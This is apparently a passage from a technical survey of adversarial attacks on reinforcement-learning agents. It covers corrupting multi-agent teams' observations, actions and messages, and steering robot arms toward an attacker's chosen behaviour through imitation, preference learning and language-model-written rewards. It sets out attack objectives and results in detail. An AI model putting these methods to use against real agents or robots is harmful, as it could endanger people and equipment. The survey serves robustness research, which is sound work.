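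An attacker may be able to alter both what an agent perceives and what it does. Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *SAJA*, study this combination with white-box access to the policies and the critic. Their attacker first alters the observations of some randomly chosen agents, lets them respond, and then slightly changes the resulting actions. Actions here are continuous, such as the direction and strength of a push, so a small change is possible. In both phases the attacker uses gradients to maximise

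$$L = -\alpha\, Q(\hat{s}, \mathbf{a}') + \beta\, \lVert \mathbf{a}' - \mathbf{a}^{(0)} \rVert_2,$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the false state, $\mathbf{a}'$ the altered joint action and $\mathbf{a}^{(0)}$ what the team would have done without interference. The first term rewards a low estimate from the critic. The second rewards any departure from normal behaviour and is there because the critic may be wrong. The weights are $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$, which Guo, Liu and Zhou chose to balance the two terms.

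Relying on the critic alone is also a problem because the formula evaluates it at the false state, while the environment's next state depends on the real one. An attacker can therefore lower the estimate by making the situation look bad, without causing a worse action.

The tests used a simulated chase in which three agents pursue one prey, or six agents pursue two. The largest drop came from altering both the observations and the actions of all three agents in the smaller task, which lowered the average reward from 194.66 to 175.38, or 9.9%. Altering only the observations lowered it to 189.20, and altering only the actions lowered it to 179.34. The joint attack lowered the reward more than either attack alone in 10 of the 12 combinations of team and number of attacked agents.

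This is weaker evidence for joint attacks than it seems. In the smaller task, random changes of the same size to both observations and actions gave an average reward of 177.22, almost as low as under the optimised attack. Each average covers 2,500 episodes with a standard deviation of about 90, so its standard error is about 1.8, and the gap between the two attacks is no larger than that. The joint attack also had the combined budget of both single attacks. When Guo, Liu and Zhou varied the split, a total budget of 0.06 divided equally between observations and actions did about as much damage as 0.04 applied to observations alone. In this task, then, an attacker with a fixed total budget would do more damage by changing only the observations.

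None of the attacks lowered one team's reward by much, because its reward was already low. In the six-agent task, that team earned only 33.67 before any attack, while a better-trained team earned 311.55.

### Attacks that never name a harmful action

All the attacks described so far use the team's reward or a critic's estimate of it. Andam and colleagues consider an attacker who has neither and can't see the agents' actions. Their attack skips the first step and makes the agents' perceptions disagree, without specifying what the agents will do as a result.

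The Misalign attack requires only the ability to read and alter observations. Its network $f_\theta$, the same one that selects victims when the attacker targets only some agents, predicts each observation $o_i$ from those of the teammates, $o_{-i}$. Such prediction works to the extent that the agents perceive the same things. The attacker then looks for changes $\delta_i$ that make the prediction as bad as possible:

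$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert f_\theta(o_{-i} + \delta_{-i}) - (o_i + \delta_i) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

In StarCraft, such changes may make each unit see a different enemy as the weakest, so the units stop firing at the same target.

In the Hadamard attack, the attacker cannot read the observations and knows only how many agents there are, how many numbers each receives and the range of those numbers. The attacker adds a fixed pattern of $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$ to each agent's observation. The patterns are orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two entry by entry and adding the results gives zero. For two agents with four numbers each, the patterns could be $(\epsilon, \epsilon, \epsilon, \epsilon)$ and $(\epsilon, -\epsilon, \epsilon, -\epsilon)$. The idea comes from a game in which two agents must catch an object together and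 the attacker shifts the object's apparent position in perpendicular directions, one for each agent. Opposite directions would separate two agents further, but this would not work for three agents because three directions cannot all be opposite to one another.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on six warehouse tasks, six StarCraft battles and ten foraging tasks. In the foraging tasks, agents collect food on a grid and sometimes must all act on the same item at once. In six of these ten tasks, at least one of the two attacks matched or beat an attack that had learned to imitate the team's policy, which requires seeing the team's actions. Misalign was nearly as effective as a white-box attack in two of the StarCraft battles. In some tasks, observations from 1,000 steps were enough to train Misalign's network.

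The results also fit the shared-perception explanation, at least for Misalign. In the warehouse, Misalign worked better as the robots' field of view widened from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 cells and their observations overlapped more. With the narrowest view, the Hadamard attack was slightly more effective than Misalign, although it uses no information about the team. But in three of the StarCraft battles, Hadamard patterns did little better than random noise.

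Andam and colleagues recommend measuring episode length as well as return, because a team that eventually finishes its task may still have wasted time and energy. Misalign lengthened episodes in the foraging tasks by up to 285%, with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.75$. With a budget of 0.1, episodes in the same task were only 6% longer, and in another task a budget of 0.15 made them almost 10% shorter.

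Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also aim at coordination, but their attacker sees and controls much more. They divide the team into two groups, $G_1$ and $G_2$, and try to stop them from influencing each other. Their measure of influence is mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. If $\boldsymbol{\tau}_t$ is the team's history up to time $t$, the influence of the second group's actions on the first is

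$$I(\mathbf{o}_{t+1}^{G_1}, \mathbf{a}_t^{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_t^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t) = I(\mathbf{o}_{t+1}^{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_t^{G_2} \mid \mathbf{a}_t^{G_1}, \boldsymbol{\tau}_t) + I(\mathbf{a}_t^{G_1}; \mathbf{a}_t^{G_2} \mid \boldsymbol{\tau}_t).$$

The first term on the right is large when what one group sees depends on what the other does. The attacker reduces it by zeroing the numbers in each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group. In one example, the attacker zeroes 35 numbers in a single unit's observation, five for each of its seven teammates, which showed where the teammates were. The second term is large when the groups coordinate their actions. To reduce it, the attacker sometimes replaces the first group's actions with those that carry the least information about the second group's actions.

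This attacker does not use the reward, but it needs all the agents' histories and trained estimators of mutual information, and it must be able to alter both observations and actions. Lee, Kang and colleagues report that the attack did more damage than conventional ones in the foraging tasks and in the second version of the StarCraft benchmark. They measure damage as lost victories or lower return, so this is a reward-degradation attack in practice, even though its formula does not contain the reward.

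### Altering messages

*Finding the Weakest Link* considers an attacker with white-box access who changes some of the messages that one agent receives. The attacker has to decide which agent to attack, which messages to change and when, and what to aim for.

Training a separate policy to find harmful actions, as Lin and colleagues did, takes a lot of computation and must be repeated for each new team. The study instead uses the victim's own action values to judge which actions are harmful. An "untargeted" attack only lowers the probability of the victim's preferred action. A "maximum-loss" attack raises the probability of the action the victim values least. A "weighted" attack is a compromise that raises the probability of each action in proportion to how far its value lies below the best action's value. The attacker also uses the gradient of the chosen objective to decide which messages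 to alter, adding up the absolute gradients for each message and altering those with the highest totals. It chooses the victim and the moments to attack in the same way.

The clearest effect was in a traffic simulation where up to 20 vehicles on crossing routes share their observations and decide at each step whether to stop or go. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per episode and the reward was −28.2. A maximum-loss attack on about half of the steps raised collisions to 18 and lowered the reward to −218.4, while an untargeted attack at the same rate lowered the reward to −31.7. Each vehicle has only two actions, so any attack that changes an action must produce the other one. The difference in reward therefore presumably comes from which vehicles each attack selects and when.

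An attacker can also learn the objective without seeing any rewards. In *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, Wu, Ye and colleagues intercept observations, messages and actions, and train networks to imitate the robots. Their attacker flips bits in the messages and gets a higher reward when the robots respond with actions they would normally have been less likely to take. In effect, this reward treats any departure from a trained team's usual behaviour as damage, on the assumption that the team behaves well. On small physical robots, the attack reduced the team's reward by an average of 201% relative to flipping the same number of bits at random. However, the rewards were so close to zero that percentages mean little, and each comparison used three episodes. In the simplest task, where one agent tells another which of three coloured places to go to, the average reward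 was −0.43 under attack and −0.21 with random flips.

### When a changed action does no harm

Most of these studies report only return and, in games, the win rate. *Finding the Weakest Link* separately measures the reward, the share of attacked steps on which the victim's action changed, and the task outcome, such as the number of collisions. In the results below, the teams share their observations, and the attacks cover about half of all steps in the traffic tasks and a quarter in navigation, where three agents have to find a place on a grid.

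| Task | Attack | Actions changed | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large junction | none | – | −28.2 | 0.14 collisions |
| Large junction | timed by ratio of values | 100% | −29.4 | 0.16 collisions |
| Large junction | maximum-loss | 99% | −218.4 | 18.03 collisions |
| Small junction | none | – | −1.33 | 0.01 collisions |
| Small junction | timed by ratio of values | 100% | −1.54 | 0.01 collisions |
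| Small junction | timed by gap between values | 38% | −8.03 | 0.65 collisions |
| Navigation | none | – | 1.56 | 2.70 agents at the goal |
| Navigation | timed by gap between values | 36% | 2.04 | 2.89 agents at the goal |

At both junctions, one attack changed every action it targeted but did almost no harm. It was timed for moments when the ratio $\max Q / (1 + \min Q)$ of the victim's action values was high. Rewards in this task are never positive, and with negative values the ratio can be highest when the choice of action matters least. If stopping is worth −5 and going −6, the ratio is 1, but if they are worth −0.1 and −10, it is only about 0.01. The attack timed by the gap between the values would pick the second case. Actions of nearly equal value are also easy to swap, which would explain why the ratio-based attack always changed them, while the gap-based attack succeeded only 38%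 of the time at the small junction. The gap-based attack still caused far more collisions, so measuring only changed actions would rank the two attacks in the wrong order.

In navigation, several attacks improved the team's performance, especially when the agents used a small set of learned messages in place of shared observations. With learned messages, one attack roughly doubled the reward, from 0.68 to 1.38, when it hit a quarter of the steps, but cut it to 0.03 when it hit three quarters. According to the study, the team had settled on an imperfect way of doing the task, so a forced change sometimes led to something better. This is a problem for any attacker who uses the victims' own values to decide what is harmful, because errors in those values also mislead the attacker.

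Reward can also fall while the outcome stays the same. In one predator–prey task with learned messages, an attack on three quarters of the steps lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7, but the predators caught about as many prey as before (4.08 compared with 4.07). The team earns 10 for each catch and loses 0.5 for each failed attempt, so the drop corresponds to about a dozen extra failed attempts.

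### What the teams did under attack

Even a large fall in return doesn't show how the agents behaved. In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) watched replays as well as counting victories. They tested StarCraft teams against three kinds of attack, all meant to minimise return. The first altered observations so that each agent became less likely to choose its preferred action. The second flipped the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in every training episode. In the third, a "traitor" inside the team learned to make the team lose. The averages over 32 games for a team of eleven Marines trained with QMIX were as follows:

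| Attack | Win rate | Team's reward | Marines lost | Enemies killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 20.00 | 2.00 | 11.00 |
| altered observations | 0% | 9.76 | 10.94 | 5.53 |
| flipped rewards in training | 0% | 0.00 | 2.09 | 0.00 |
| traitor | 6.25% | 9.88 | 10.69 | 4.81 |

When their observations were altered, the Marines went into battle much as usual but acted chaotically and did not cooperate. With a traitor in the team, ten Marines fought normally while the traitor hid behind them. The two rewards, 9.76 and 9.88, are almost equal, so nobody could tell from the rewards alone which had happened.

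The team that had trained on flipped rewards ran away. Guo and colleagues explain that the highest rewards come from damaging and killing enemies, so flipping them taught the agents to avoid doing either, while dying remained undesirable. But the attack does not always make a team flee. When it was used on a team trained with MAPPO in the same battle, all eleven Marines died and killed almost no enemies, which looks more like surrender.

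The training method also made a large difference when the attack altered observations. In Guo and colleagues' tests, QMIX teams under this attack won 9.4% of their games in one battle and 0% in the other, while MAPPO teams won 65.6% and 31.3%. Guo and colleagues write that the attack pushed win rates below 15%, but their results show this only for QMIX.

An earlier attack by Lin and colleagues produced similar behaviour. The Stalker they attacked also moved away from its team at the start, stayed hidden until the others were almost beaten, and then walked towards the enemy and usually died. It occasionally lured teammates along. When the attacker used a cruder rule and made the Stalker take the action it valued least, the Stalker hid and was still alive when the game ended. In both studies, the attackers aimed only to make the team's reward as low as possible, and the learning algorithm found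 hiding as a way to do it.

The agents' behaviour can depend on how the attacker estimates harm. Lee, Kang and colleagues observed that attacks which minimise QMIX's value estimates often make units move back and forth, which they attributed to those estimates being poor for bad actions. Their own attack made units retreat consistently, because a unit that withdraws has little influence on its teammates. In one battle, a medical unit flew away from the wounded units it would normally have healed.

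Attacks meant only to lower reward can look like steering to an observer. In the task with three coloured places, Wu and colleagues found that their attack sent the listening robot to a completely wrong place. The attacker had not chosen a place for the robot to go, and the experiment measured only lost reward and missed targets.

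## Turning an intention into a target the attack can pursue

An attacker who wants a low return can start by reversing the sign of the victims' reward, but one who wants a robot arm to close a window has no such starting point and must first express that goal as an objective an optimiser can pursue. There are several ways to do this, and each can leave out part of the intention or add something to it. The experiments in this section all attack a single agent. A target for a team would also have to specify how the agents should coordinate their actions.

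### A chosen state, a range of actions or a whole policy

The shortest way to describe the intention is as a state in which the window is closed. The enchanting attack of Lin, Hong and colleagues also used a state as its target. The attacker must be able to specify the state and work out how the victim could reach it. Yamabe and colleagues review four attacks that lure an agent to a chosen state and note that all four need white-box access. One of them places visual patterns on physical objects instead of altering observations.

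An arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the window has still reached the target state. A target state can also be too specific, because a complete state includes the final position of the gripper, which the attacker probably doesn't care about. A set of states, such as all those in which the window is within 5 cm of closed, is closer to the intention.

An attacker can also specify part of an action. *SEBA* (2025) describes an attack on agents that choose actions from images. In one experiment, the attacker picks one component of the action and an interval between −1 and 1, and the attack succeeds whenever the component falls inside that interval. The attacker needs to know little beyond what the component controls. However, this success rate measures control over separate actions, not over a course of behaviour. For example, an arm that always pushes left will close a window only if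 it is already touching the handle.

A full target policy $\pi^\dagger$ specifies an action for every state, so the attacker can compare the victim's behavior with it at each step. Such a policy is hard to get, because training one normally requires a reward or some other statement of the same intention.

Having a target policy doesn't make the attack easy either. As a baseline, Yamabe and colleagues gave an attacker the target policy and white-box access to the victim. At each step, the attacker used gradients to search for

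$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} d\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}),\, \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

the permitted false observation that brings the victim's next action closest to the target's. Over ten Meta-World tasks, this attack made the arm complete the attacker's task in 11% of episodes on average, compared with 2% for random noise. Yamabe and colleagues blame the step-by-step search, which left a large mismatch in many of the states along the way. If no false observation produces the right action now, an attacker who plans ahead may still be able to move the arm to a place where one does.

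A target policy can also specify bad actions, because it learned what to do in the states it visits itself, and an attacked arm may end up in different ones.

### A hand-written reward and two measures of steering

The attacker can define what counts as progress with a reward function and leave the optimiser to find the method. Two existing attacks, SA-RL and PA-AD, were designed to minimise the victim's reward but can optimise any other reward instead. SA-RL uses ordinary reinforcement learning to train a policy that outputs false observations. PA-AD splits the task between a learned "director", which chooses how the victim's choice of action should shift, and an "actor", which uses the victim's gradients to find a false observation that causes the shift.

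The attacker needs code that scores every step. For the Meta-World experiments this code already existed, because the benchmark includes a reward function for each task and its opposite. These functions reward partial progress, such as moving the gripper towards the window handle, because an arm rewarded only for closing the window would rarely learn to close it. An arm can therefore collect a good deal of reward without finishing the task.

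This affects how to measure steering. Yamabe and colleagues report the *attack reward*, the reward the victim earns on the attacker's task while under attack, and compare it with the *target reward*, the reward earned by a policy trained directly on that task. They also report the *success rate*, the share of episodes that the benchmark marks as completed. Attack reward and success rate can disagree badly. When the aim was to make the arm pull a handle, the step-by-step attack earned 2,198 and succeeded in 6% of episodes, while PA-AD earned 2,065 and succeeded in 70%. The target reward was 4,442. The disagreement may be because an arm that finishes late earns little more than one that hovers near the handle throughout.

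The success rate is closer to the intention, but it depends on a threshold. In the version of the tasks that Bai and colleagues use, success requires a door lock to end within 2 cm of its goal and a faucet within 7 cm. Like a target state, the success rate also does not measure the route.

### Demonstrations

An attacker who cannot write a reward for closing a window may still be able to record themselves closing it a few times by remote control. Yamabe and colleagues use such recordings in their *Behavior Imitation Attack*, presented at ICLR 2026.

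Imitation learning normally trains a policy to behave like the one in the recordings. Here, the composite of the attacker's rule $\nu$ and the victim's policy $\pi$ should behave that way. Standard algorithms would train this composite using gradients that pass through the victim's network, but an attacker without white-box access cannot compute those gradients.

The solution is to treat the victim as part of the environment. Yamabe and colleagues define a new decision problem in which the attacker is the agent and its "action" is the false observation $\hat{s}$. The next state then follows the probability

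$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a).$$

For an attacker of the warehouse robot described earlier, showing the robot a clear aisle is an action that puts it in the aisle 90% of the time, and showing an occupied one does so 5% of the time. The attacker can learn these rates by trying both, without knowing the robot's weights.

The new problem also needs a reward. The natural choice is $-u(d_\star)$, the score based on the best discriminator between the victim's behaviour and the target. But this score depends on the victim's action, which is not the attacker's own action in the new problem. The theorem therefore averages it over the actions that could have led from $s$ to $s'$:

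$$\hat{R}(s, \hat{s}, s') = -\,\frac{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)\, u\big(d_\star(s, a, s')\big)}{\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)} \quad \text{if } \hat{s} \in B(s),$$

and sets the reward to a large negative constant $C$ if $\hat{s}$ is outside the budget.

The proof compares the value of each state in the two problems. Multiplying $\hat{R}$ by $\hat{p}$ cancels the denominator, so an attacker who always presents $\hat{s} = \nu(s)$ has the value

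$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\big[-u(d_\star(s, a, s')) + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

This equals what the attacked victim would collect in the original environment if $-u(d_\star)$ were its reward, so the same attack is optimal in both problems. The constant must satisfy $C + \gamma M/(1-\gamma) < m/(1-\gamma)$, where $M$ and $m$ are the highest and lowest possible rewards within the budget. An attacker who broke the budget once and then received the highest reward forever would do worse than one who received the lowest reward forever, so the optimal attack never breaks the budget.

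The theorem takes the best discriminator as given, although it depends on the attack. The practical algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Run the victim under the current attack and record states, false observations, actions and next states.
2. Train the discriminator $D(s, a)$ to give high values to the victim's behaviour and low values to the demonstrations.
3. Train the attacker by reinforcement learning with the reward $-\log D(s, a)$, which is high when the victim's behaviour resembles the demonstrations.

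The experiments keep $\hat{s}$ inside the budget directly, without the penalty $C$. If the discriminator compares $s$ and $s'$ instead of $s$ and $a$, the attacker does not need to see actions, so the attack is possible with no-box access.

### What imitation achieved

Yamabe and colleagues trained ten victims on five pairs of opposite Meta-World tasks and tried to make each perform the opposite of what it had learned. The attacker had 20 recorded episodes of the target behaviour and, in the version shown here, could see the victim's actions. The last column gives the success rate of SA-RL given the true reward function for the target task. Each figure is based on 50 episodes.

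| Target behaviour | Target reward | Attack reward, imitation | Share of target | Success, imitation | Success, SA-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| close window | 4,543 | 3,962 | 87% | 72% | 100% |
| open window | 4,508 | 566 | 13% | 12% | 6% |
| close drawer | 4,868 | 4,760 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| open drawer | 4,713 | 1,556 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| close faucet | 4,754 | 3,316 | 70% | 68% | 68% |
| open faucet | 4,544 | 3,031 | 67% | 12% | 0% |
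| press handle | 4,546 | 4,631 | 102% | 100% | 98% |
| pull handle | 4,442 | 4,268 | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| lock door | 3,845 | 2,043 | 53% | 50% | 46% |
| unlock door | 4,690 | 3,336 | 71% | 64% | 68% |

Each attack succeeded 58% of the time on average across the ten tasks, so recordings were as useful to the attacker as the reward function. The imitation attack still succeeded 55% of the time without access to the victim's actions. Yamabe and colleagues explain that a given action in Meta-World always has the same effect, so the attacker can learn nearly as much from the change of state as from the action itself.

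The faucet results also differ by measure. The imitation attack earned two thirds of the target reward for opening the faucet but succeeded in only 12% of episodes.

The attack's reward barely changed when it used as few as four of the 20 recorded episodes. It fell only with a single episode, probably because the objects' starting positions vary and one recording covers only one arrangement. However, the recordings came from a policy that Yamabe and colleagues had fully trained on the target task with its reward function, so the experiment does not show whether a person with a joystick could produce good enough demonstrations.

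Opening the window and opening the drawer were the clearest failures. Random noise alone earned 322 and 841 on these tasks, so the attack added little for the window and never got the drawer open. Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to the large difference between what the victims normally do and what the target requires. Two other results support them. White-box access combined with the true reward didn't help, as PA-AD succeeded 2% of the time with the window and never with the drawer. Better demonstrations made little difference either. Yamabe and colleagues repeated the attack with target policies of different quality:

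| Target behaviour | Target rewards of three policies | Attack rewards |
|---|---|---|
| close window | 803 / 3,389 / 4,543 | 777 / 3,298 / 3,962 |
| open window | 461 / 2,076 / 4,508 | 358 / 585 / 566 |

The victim's behaviour improved with the demonstrations when the aim was to close the window, but the attack reward levelled off below 600 when the aim was to open it. An observation attack can only elicit responses the victim already has, and an arm that has learned to push a window shut may not pull it open for any observation within the budget. This limit applies to these victims at a budget of $\epsilon = 0.3$. Larger budgets raised the attack reward in every task where Yamabe and colleagues varied the budget.

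### What else a demonstration contains

A recording shows the intended result along with every incidental detail of how the demonstrator achieved it. Yamabe and colleagues encountered this problem with simulated robots that they had trained to run at a moderate speed and that the attacker wanted to run faster. For HalfCheetah, one of these robots, an attack that maximised the running reward earned 4,023, while the imitation attack earned 3,602, close to the 3,688 of the policy it imitated.

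The reward-based attacker could leave the robot alone whenever it was already running the right way. The imitation attacker kept trying to change its gait to match the recordings, which, according to Yamabe and colleagues, disrupted movements that were already stable. How much these corrections hurt the attack varies, though. With the robot called Hopper, the imitation attacker did slightly better than the reward-based one, scoring 3,198 against 3,056.

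Demonstrations do not have to show the behaviour the attacker wants. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker's only information about the victim is a set of recordings of the task done safely, which may come from a different controller. The attacker has no access to the true safety rules, so it chooses false observations using a substitute policy and its own model of the safety constraints. This suits an attacker who wants any kind of unsafe behaviour. However, a constraint model based on safe recordings may treat anything unusual as unsafe, even if it is harmless.

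### Human preferences

Recognising a behaviour is often easier than performing or defining it. In RAT (Bai et al., AAAI 2025), the attacker only has to say which of two short stretches of behaviour is closer to the intention. RAT turns these judgements into an attack with four components that are trained at the same time.

The *preference model* is a learned reward $\hat{r}$. If $\sigma^0$ and $\sigma^1$ are two segments of 50 steps each, the model gives the probability that the attacker prefers $\sigma^0$ as

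$$P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^0, a_t^0)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^0, a_t^0) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)} .$$

If the rewards add up to 3 for the first segment and 1 for the second, the model predicts that the attacker will prefer the first with probability 0.88. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the attacker's actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the attacker chose the first segment and 2.13 if the attacker chose the second, so a wrong prediction leads to a much larger correction.

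The *intention policy* $\pi^\dagger$ learns to maximise $\hat{r}$ by ordinary reinforcement learning. It controls the robot directly, so neither the victim's learned behaviour nor the attack budget restricts it.

The *adversary* $\nu$ supplies the false observations. It minimises the divergence between the attacked victim and the intention policy,

$$\mathcal{L}(\nu) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[h(s)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde{\pi}_\nu(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

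and does so with white-box access to the victim.

The *state weighting* $h(s)$ determines how much a mismatch in each state matters. A mismatch while the arm is far from the window may be harmless, whereas one at the handle may ruin the attempt. RAT scores the attacked victim with the critic that it trained for the intention policy. It raises $h(s)$ if a small adjustment that reduces the mismatch in state $s$ would also improve this score, and lowers $h(s)$ if the adjustment would worsen the score.

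To collect training data, RAT also lets the attacked victim control the arm for a random number of steps, then has the intention policy take over for the rest of the episode. The intention policy therefore trains in states that the attacked victim actually reaches, where a separately trained target policy could produce poor target actions. This requires the attacker to control the robot, or a simulation of it, while preparing the attack.

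Bai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training converges to a point where small changes no longer improve the objectives, but this does not guarantee that the victim does what the attacker wants.

### RAT's results

In the opposite-task experiments, RAT succeeded in 91% of episodes on average across eight Meta-World tasks, with a range of 77.5% to 99%. SA-RL and PA-AD, which used the true reward function for the target task, averaged 24% and 23%. Their best result was PA-AD's 88.5% on closing a drawer, where RAT reached 92%.

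RAT succeeded with both windows and drawers in either direction, including the two cases where the imitation attack failed. This doesn't show that RAT is the stronger method, because the experiments differed too much. The victims had learned with different algorithms, and RAT had white-box access. RAT's budget of 0.1 also isn't directly comparable to Yamabe and colleagues' 0.3, because they rescaled the inputs before applying theirs. If Bai and colleagues applied their budget to positions in metres, the attacker could shift a handle's apparent position by up to 10 cm along each axis.

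In another set of tasks, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object far from its normal goal. RAT averaged 85%, but SA-RL with the true reward did better on two of the eight tasks. The difference was negligible for one drawer task (100% against 97.5%) and large for one window task (99% against 72.5%). RAT's result on the window task had a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which suggests that the attack worked almost perfectly in some training runs and hardly at all in others.

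Bai and colleagues then removed parts of RAT one at a time. The table shows success rates averaged over five runs. The first two rows are from the displaced-object tasks, and the others are from the opposite tasks.

| Task | Full RAT | No state weighting | No shared control in training | No intention policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawer open | 99.1% | 91.3% | 68.0% | 21.7% |
| drawer close | 80.9% | 70.2% | 26.0% | 8.0% |
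| faucet open | 84.4% | 89.8% | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| faucet close | 95.1% | 94.1% | 59.1% | 13.0% |

Without the intention policy, the attack's success rates fell sharply, to about those of SA-RL when it had to use a reward learned from preferences (26%, 4%, 0% and 8% on the same four tasks). Removing the state weighting made a modest difference, and opening the faucet went slightly better without it.

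Bai and colleagues suggest that SA-RL fails with preferences because the only behaviors it can offer for comparison are those the victim can be made to perform. If the attacked arm never gets near the handle, every comparison is between two failures, and the preference model can't learn to recognize success. RAT's intention policy can reach the handle itself. This difference would also explain why extra labels did not reliably help SA-RL. On the displaced-object version of the drawer-open task, SA-RL's success rate was 28% with 7,000 labels and 13% with 9,000. RAT's rose from 66% with 3,000 labels to 97% with 9,000.

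The number of labels is also the main practical objection to the method. At ten seconds per comparison, a person would need 25 hours to give 9,000 labels. In these experiments, a script gave them instead, always preferring the segment with the higher true reward. RAT therefore had indirect access to the same reward function as the attacks it was compared with, and was not tested with a tired or inconsistent judge.

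Preferences would be most useful for behaviours that have no ready-made reward. Bai and colleagues show RAT making a simulated walker balance on one foot and HalfCheetah perform a kind of push-up, but they illustrate these behaviours with pictures and give no success rates for them. Another risk with preferences is that a judge can only penalise what appears in the segments, so if the arm never breaks the glass during training, no label will penalise breaking it.

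### A reward written by a language model

A language model can write a reward function from a description in ordinary language. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for attacks by an adversarial agent on a single victim, for example in a wrestling match between two simulated humanoids. The attacks aim only to make the victim perform badly, so the paper shows how the method works but not whether it can steer a victim towards a chosen behaviour.

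The attacker gives GPT-4o a description of the game, the meaning of every number in the observation and the conditions for winning. GPT-4o then writes four candidate reward functions in Python, and an adversarial agent trains briefly on each. A second copy of the model reads the training statistics, mainly the win rates, and picks the best candidate, which goes into the next prompt for GPT-4o to improve. Four rounds are enough, with 32 calls to the model in total.

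In the wrestling game, an adversary trained on the generated reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 37% for one rewarded only for winning and 51% for one that also minimised the victim's reward. The generated reward also did better than both alternatives in the other five games, including three in which a hostile car interferes with a self-driving one.

The published wrestling reward shows how such code can differ from its description. Jiang and colleagues describe part of it as a score for controlling the ring and destabilising the opponent. Judging by the list of observations in their prompt, the ring-control term compares the attacker's distance from the edge with the opponent's observation of that same distance, so it stays close to zero whichever wrestler is nearer the edge. Another term is positive when the opponent is standing *more* upright than the attacker. Both appear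 to be mistakes, but their weights are small and the code also gives a large bonus for winning, which may be why the attack still worked.

The selection process did not remove these terms because it uses the win rate and does not check whether each line of code does what it should. An attacker who wanted to steer a victim would have to replace the win rate with a test for the chosen behaviour. That test is simple to write if the goal is a closed window, but if the goal is "drive in a way that makes passengers nervous", writing it is most of the original problem of turning an intention into a target.

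### Whether the objective or the optimiser matters more

Removing the intention policy ruined RAT, while removing the state weighting hardly affected it. This suggests that the objective matters more than refinements to the optimiser. But the intention policy also changes which states the attacker explores, and removing shared control from training badly weakened the attack, even though shared control doesn't change the formula for the objective.

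The baselines of Bai and colleagues allow a cleaner comparison, because they vary one thing at a time. These are average success rates over the eight tasks in each set:

| Attack | Reward | Displaced objects | Opposite tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL | true | 63% | 24% |
| SA-RL | learned from preferences | 13% | 14% |
| PA-AD | true | 1% | 23% |

With displaced objects, giving SA-RL a worse objective lowered the attack's performance by 50 percentage points, and replacing SA-RL with PA-AD while keeping the true reward lowered it by 62. On the opposite tasks, neither change made much difference because all the combinations did poorly. These results do not show that the objective matters more than the optimiser.

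Which optimiser works better can depend on what the victim observes. Yamabe and colleagues compared the same two attacks in a small maze, where the attacker wanted a mediocre agent to reach its goal faster. When the agent observed coordinates, SA-RL scored 0.91 and PA-AD 0.89, against a target reward of 0.96. When it observed images, SA-RL scored 0.50 and PA-AD 0.92. The imitation attack scored 0.94 with coordinates and 0.48 with images. An image contains so many numbers that an attacker without the victim's gradients struggles to find a useful change. A failed attack is therefore poor evidence that an agent cannot be steered, since another optimiser with the same objective may succeed.

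Once the optimiser works, the objective matters more than further improvements to the optimiser. In the window-closing experiment with the weakest target policy, the imitation attack earned 777 out of a possible 803, so it reproduced the target almost perfectly. A good target policy earns 4,543 on the same task. A better optimiser could have added at most 26 points, whereas better demonstrations added more than 3,000.

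## Making several agents change together

The target behavior for a team can include a relation between the agents' actions, such as "both robots use the same door". An attacker who has learned to steer each robot separately, for example by imitation or with RAT, may still fail to make them use the same door.

### Matching each agent separately

Suppose the two robots from the earlier example choose between a left and a right door. The attacker wants them both to go left half the time and both to go right the other half. Each robot should then go left with probability 0.5, and an attacker could try to reproduce this for each robot separately.

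| Outcome | Target | Each robot matched separately |
|---|---|---|
| both left | 50% | 25% |
| both right | 50% | 25% |
| different doors | 0% | 50% |

Each robot does what its own part of the target requires, but the two end up at different doors half the time. A mismatch earns nothing in the two-door game, so the average reward falls from 10 to 5.

Suppose the target policy $\pi^\dagger$ sends two robots to the same door, picked with equal probability from two, but the attacker can only make the robots choose independently. If each robot picks either door with equal probability, the divergences for the individual robots add up to zero and the attack looks perfect. However, the robots sometimes go to different doors, which never happens under the target, so the divergence between the joint policies, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde{\pi} \,\|\, \pi^\dagger)$, is infinite. The attacker minimises this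 divergence by always sending both robots to one fixed door, which reduces it to $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ but loses the target's variety. If the attacker minimises $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\dagger \,\|\, \tilde{\pi})$ instead, the best independent choice is for each robot to pick either door with equal probability, which also gives a divergence of $\log 2$ but loses the coordination.

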